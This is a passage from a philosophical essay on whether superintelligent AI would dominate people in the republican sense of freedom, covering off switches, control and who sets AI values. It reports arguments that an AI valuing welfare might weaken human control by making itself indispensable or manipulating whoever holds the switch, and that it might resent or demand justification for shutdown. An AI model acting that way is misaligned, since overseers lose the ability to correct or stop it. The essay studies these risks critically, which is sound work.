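So the first premise holds if it means that we have a strong reason to want freedom, but not if it means that nothing could outweigh that reason. Sparrow doesn't need the stronger claim. He accepts that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become an AI's pets, though he thinks the benefits would have to be spectacular. The parents of a child with an incurable cancer might reasonably think that a cure would be spectacular enough. Luck accepts that even the right kind of AI would reduce our freedom, and he isn't confident that a friendly AI would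 be the right kind. He and Sparrow disagree mainly about how bad the loss of freedom would be.

Even a loss that other goods could outweigh matters when deciding whether to risk building a superintelligence. Luck compares the decision to boarding a plane. Most of us accept a small chance of a crash because we expect to arrive safely. Few of us would board if the *best* possible outcome were a hijacking that ended, after a few traumatic days, with everyone alive.

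### Can an AI be a master?

All this assumes that a machine can dominate people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, republicans usually hold that only agents, things that can act intentionally on their beliefs and desires, can dominate. Sparks and Jayaram left open whether very advanced AI is an agent in this sense. A superintelligence that makes plans, revises them when the facts change and pursues its goals for years would behave like one. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect companies to have strong incentives to build AI agents rather than tools.

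It seems that an unconscious superintelligence with goals and plans could still be our master, though republicans wrote their theory with human beings in mind and it doesn't settle the question. Someone might object that only a conscious being has real beliefs and desires. An unconscious superintelligence would then be more like the hillside above Ana's road than the owner of Ben's gate. It might be dangerous, but it would be nobody's master, and if we knew that it would never do any harm, we would have nothing to complain about. This view has the strange consequence that if two machines had the same abilities and treated people in exactly the same way, but only one was conscious, only that one would make people unfree.

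Pettit also requires a dominator to know about its power. A superintelligence would meet this condition, because anything that understood the world so well would almost certainly understand what it could do to us.

Kolodny reaches a different result. Pettit quotes Kolodny's ideal as "having no other individual as master", and only natural persons count as individuals. Kolodny can therefore object to any people who direct the AI, but if nobody directs it, he has to find something else wrong with the situation or accept it.

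For now, people direct AI systems. Maas argues in *Making Sense of Digital Domination* that some seemingly innocent AI systems dominate citizens, whose basic liberties increasingly depend on those systems. If a system has no goals of its own, it seems more accurate to say that the people who run it use it to dominate others.

The same would be true of a superintelligence that did whatever its owners wanted. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that its owners would have more power than anyone has ever had, and could take over in secret or manipulate the public into accepting them as leaders. They think that probably no human can be trusted with so much power, and they treat this as a risk of catastrophic misuse. A republican would object even if the owners were completely trustworthy.

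So an AI that is aligned only in the narrow sense leaves the public with human masters. If the AI is built to refuse improper orders, even from the company that built it, the company's directors lose some of this power. But if neither they nor anyone else can correct the AI or switch it off, the AI becomes the public's new master.

### Training it to value freedom

A developer could respond by making the AI care about human freedom, as broad alignment would require. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow written specifications of their behaviour, gives an example of what this might involve. A user suggests that superintelligent AI would probably govern better than humans. The bad answer is to agree enthusiastically, and the good one is to reply that human flourishing typically involves "agency and self-determination" and that AI should inform human decisions while people remain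 in charge.

If freedom were only the absence of interference, an AI that always acted on this answer would leave people completely free. It would also address much of Mill's worry, because it would leave people to choose their own aims.

A friendly superintelligence wouldn't satisfy a republican, because non-domination depends on what people can do about the AI, not on whether it is friendly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettit generally requires an external check that removes the option of interfering or keeps the powerful party from considering it. He accepts an internal restraint only if it is disabling, like a deep-seated neurosis. A master with a paralysing fear of whips can't whip anyone, but one who merely thinks whipping is wrong could change his mind.

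A trained commitment to human freedom looks more like a belief than a paralysing fear. In *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should make it impossible for an AI to violate the most important norms, instead of relying on it to choose not to.

A better version of the reply is that an AI that really cared about non-domination would see that its power was the problem and might try to give it up, as some masters have freed their slaves. But freeing a slave ends the domination only if the law or the master's neighbours would stop the master from taking him back whenever he likes.

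Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, explains why it would be hard to limit a superintelligence so that people don't depend on its goodwill. If it accepts limits that it could overcome, people still depend on its goodwill. If the limits must hold however clever it becomes, nobody has yet shown how to build them. If it isn't clever enough to overcome them, it isn't the superintelligence in question. Republican theorists normally recommend changing institutions when someone has too much power, but Rost points out that this doesn't work when the power comes from a gap in ability.

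Good values might lead the AI to make itself less capable, or to help people build limits that it couldn't later remove. Either would make people freer. But if the AI has no way to give up its power, people will be free only with its permission, even if it acts on everything that matters morally. Broad alignment is therefore not enough for freedom in the republican sense, unless it also changes who holds the power.

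### The power to switch it off

Suppose people could always refuse the AI's help or switch it off. They would then be in much the same position as Andrea, who can always get her key back from Bob. A reliable off switch seems to provide the check that a friendly disposition can't.

It would matter who held the power to refuse, because if only the company's directors could use it, the public would depend on them instead of on the AI. The power would also have to be more than a right to object. Rost describes how twelve national parliaments objected in 2012 to a draft European law on collective action, which obliged the European Commission to review the draft. The Commission withdrew it, but the rules would have allowed the Commission to keep it, and the reason it gave was a lack of political support among governments. If a superintelligence could consider our refusal and then go ahead anyway,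 we would have no real power to refuse.

People might also have a working off switch and never use it. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that an AI can value human welfare and still have a reason to weaken human control. Destroying humanity would defeat its purpose, but being switched off might too, because it could then no longer help anyone. It could make a shutdown less likely without hurting people, for example by making itself indispensable or by influencing whoever controls the switch.

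Valuing the overseers' welfare might not restrain the AI much. Suppose 1,000 people control the switch and the AI adds up the welfare of all eight billion people. The overseers are one person in every eight million, so whatever they lose when the AI manipulates them hardly affects the total.

Clark's conclusion depends on the AI being certain of its goal and seeing no value in correction. An AI that is unsure what people want has a reason to let them stop it, because their decision to stop it is evidence of what they want. But the more accurate the AI is about people's interests, the less it can learn from being overruled, and an AI that was never wrong would learn nothing. Perfect accuracy would therefore remove this reason to accept human control, and the AI would need another, such as valuing people's power to overrule it as an end in itself.

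People also have to be able to use the switch without disastrous consequences. If the AI ran the hospitals and the food supply, switching it off could kill millions of people, so a threat to do so would be no more credible than a threat to quit from a worker with no savings. People would need to keep other ways of doing essential things, even if those ways were worse.

Rost doubts that people could contest a superintelligence's decisions, because they couldn't tell when it was interfering arbitrarily. This seems only partly right. A patient can refuse an operation without understanding surgery, and her refusal is effective if the surgeon has to respect it. But someone deciding whether to switch off a superintelligence needs to know what it is doing. If she learns this only from the AI, it could mislead her without saying anything false.

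Even a virtuous AI might resent people's power to switch it off. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) suggests that a disposition to demand justification when humans intervene is among the qualities that would help an AI flourish. Such a demand would have some fairness, because an AI that is enough of an agent to dominate people may also be enough of one to be dominated by them. People who could switch it off on a whim would have the kind of power that republicans condemn. Sparrow himself sees "a profound tension between AI's freedom and our own". People could reduce this tension by using the switch only under public rules, as a decent state does with its power over citizens, but those rules couldn't let the AI veto its own shutdown.

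None of this helps if the superintelligence can defeat every check, because it can then stop the switch from working. Sparrow's conclusion follows if we grant that the AI has that much power. But a system can be highly intelligent without being powerful. If it controls no weapons, factories or networks, and people can switch it off without disaster, it needn't be anyone's master. Developers can't do much about Sparrow's other premises, but they may be able to make the third one false by limiting the AI's abilities as well as its goals.

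### Who chooses its values?

Someone has to choose such a system's values before it is switched on. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, ask whether making that choice for other people can amount to coercion. Their example is an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat because its values forbid it. They say that if this is coercion, the coercer is whoever set the assistant's values, with the AI only as the means.

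Whether this is coercion depends on the alternatives. If you can easily use a different assistant or go to the butcher's yourself, the assistant coerces you no more than a shop that sells only vegan food. But this changes if everyone has to shop through that one assistant. A single superintelligence that ran most things would leave people with no alternatives, so whoever chose its values could coerce all of them.

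A republican would object even if the company had chosen values that suited you perfectly. The company wouldn't be coercing you in Steingrüber and Baum's sense, but it could change those values at any time.

One answer is to let the people affected choose the AI's values. Reasonable people disagree deeply about morality, and nobody can prove which values are correct, but a fair vote might still justify the choice. Steingrüber and Baum see two difficulties. First, somebody has to choose the voting rules, and people who reject those rules may reject the result. Second, the values everyone shares may be too few to guide an AI, and if officials add more, they are again imposing values on people who don't share them.

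Coercion could also be prevented without voting if experts chose the values of several different AIs and people could move freely between them. Steingrüber and Baum favour a mixture of expert judgment and public participation, with safeguards against monopoly. But having several AIs helps only while people can leave them. If several superintelligences ran everything and kept one another in check, people would still be under their control, like Simpson's slave with three masters.

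Democratic alignment also requires that people keep control after the vote. Andrea can ask for her key back, but people who voted once on the values of an AI they could never change would only have chosen their master, and their children would have had no choice at all. Rost therefore discusses an AI whose authority would lapse unless human institutions regularly renewed it, which again requires that those institutions be able to stop the AI.

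Governments can check the developers sooner than that, because developers are people and companies that courts can punish. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), proposes laws requiring outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. Under his plan, the government could block the training or release of a dangerous model, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). These measures are mainly for safety, but a power to block training would also let a public authority refuse a superintelligence before it existed, when the refusal wouldn't need the superintelligence's consent.
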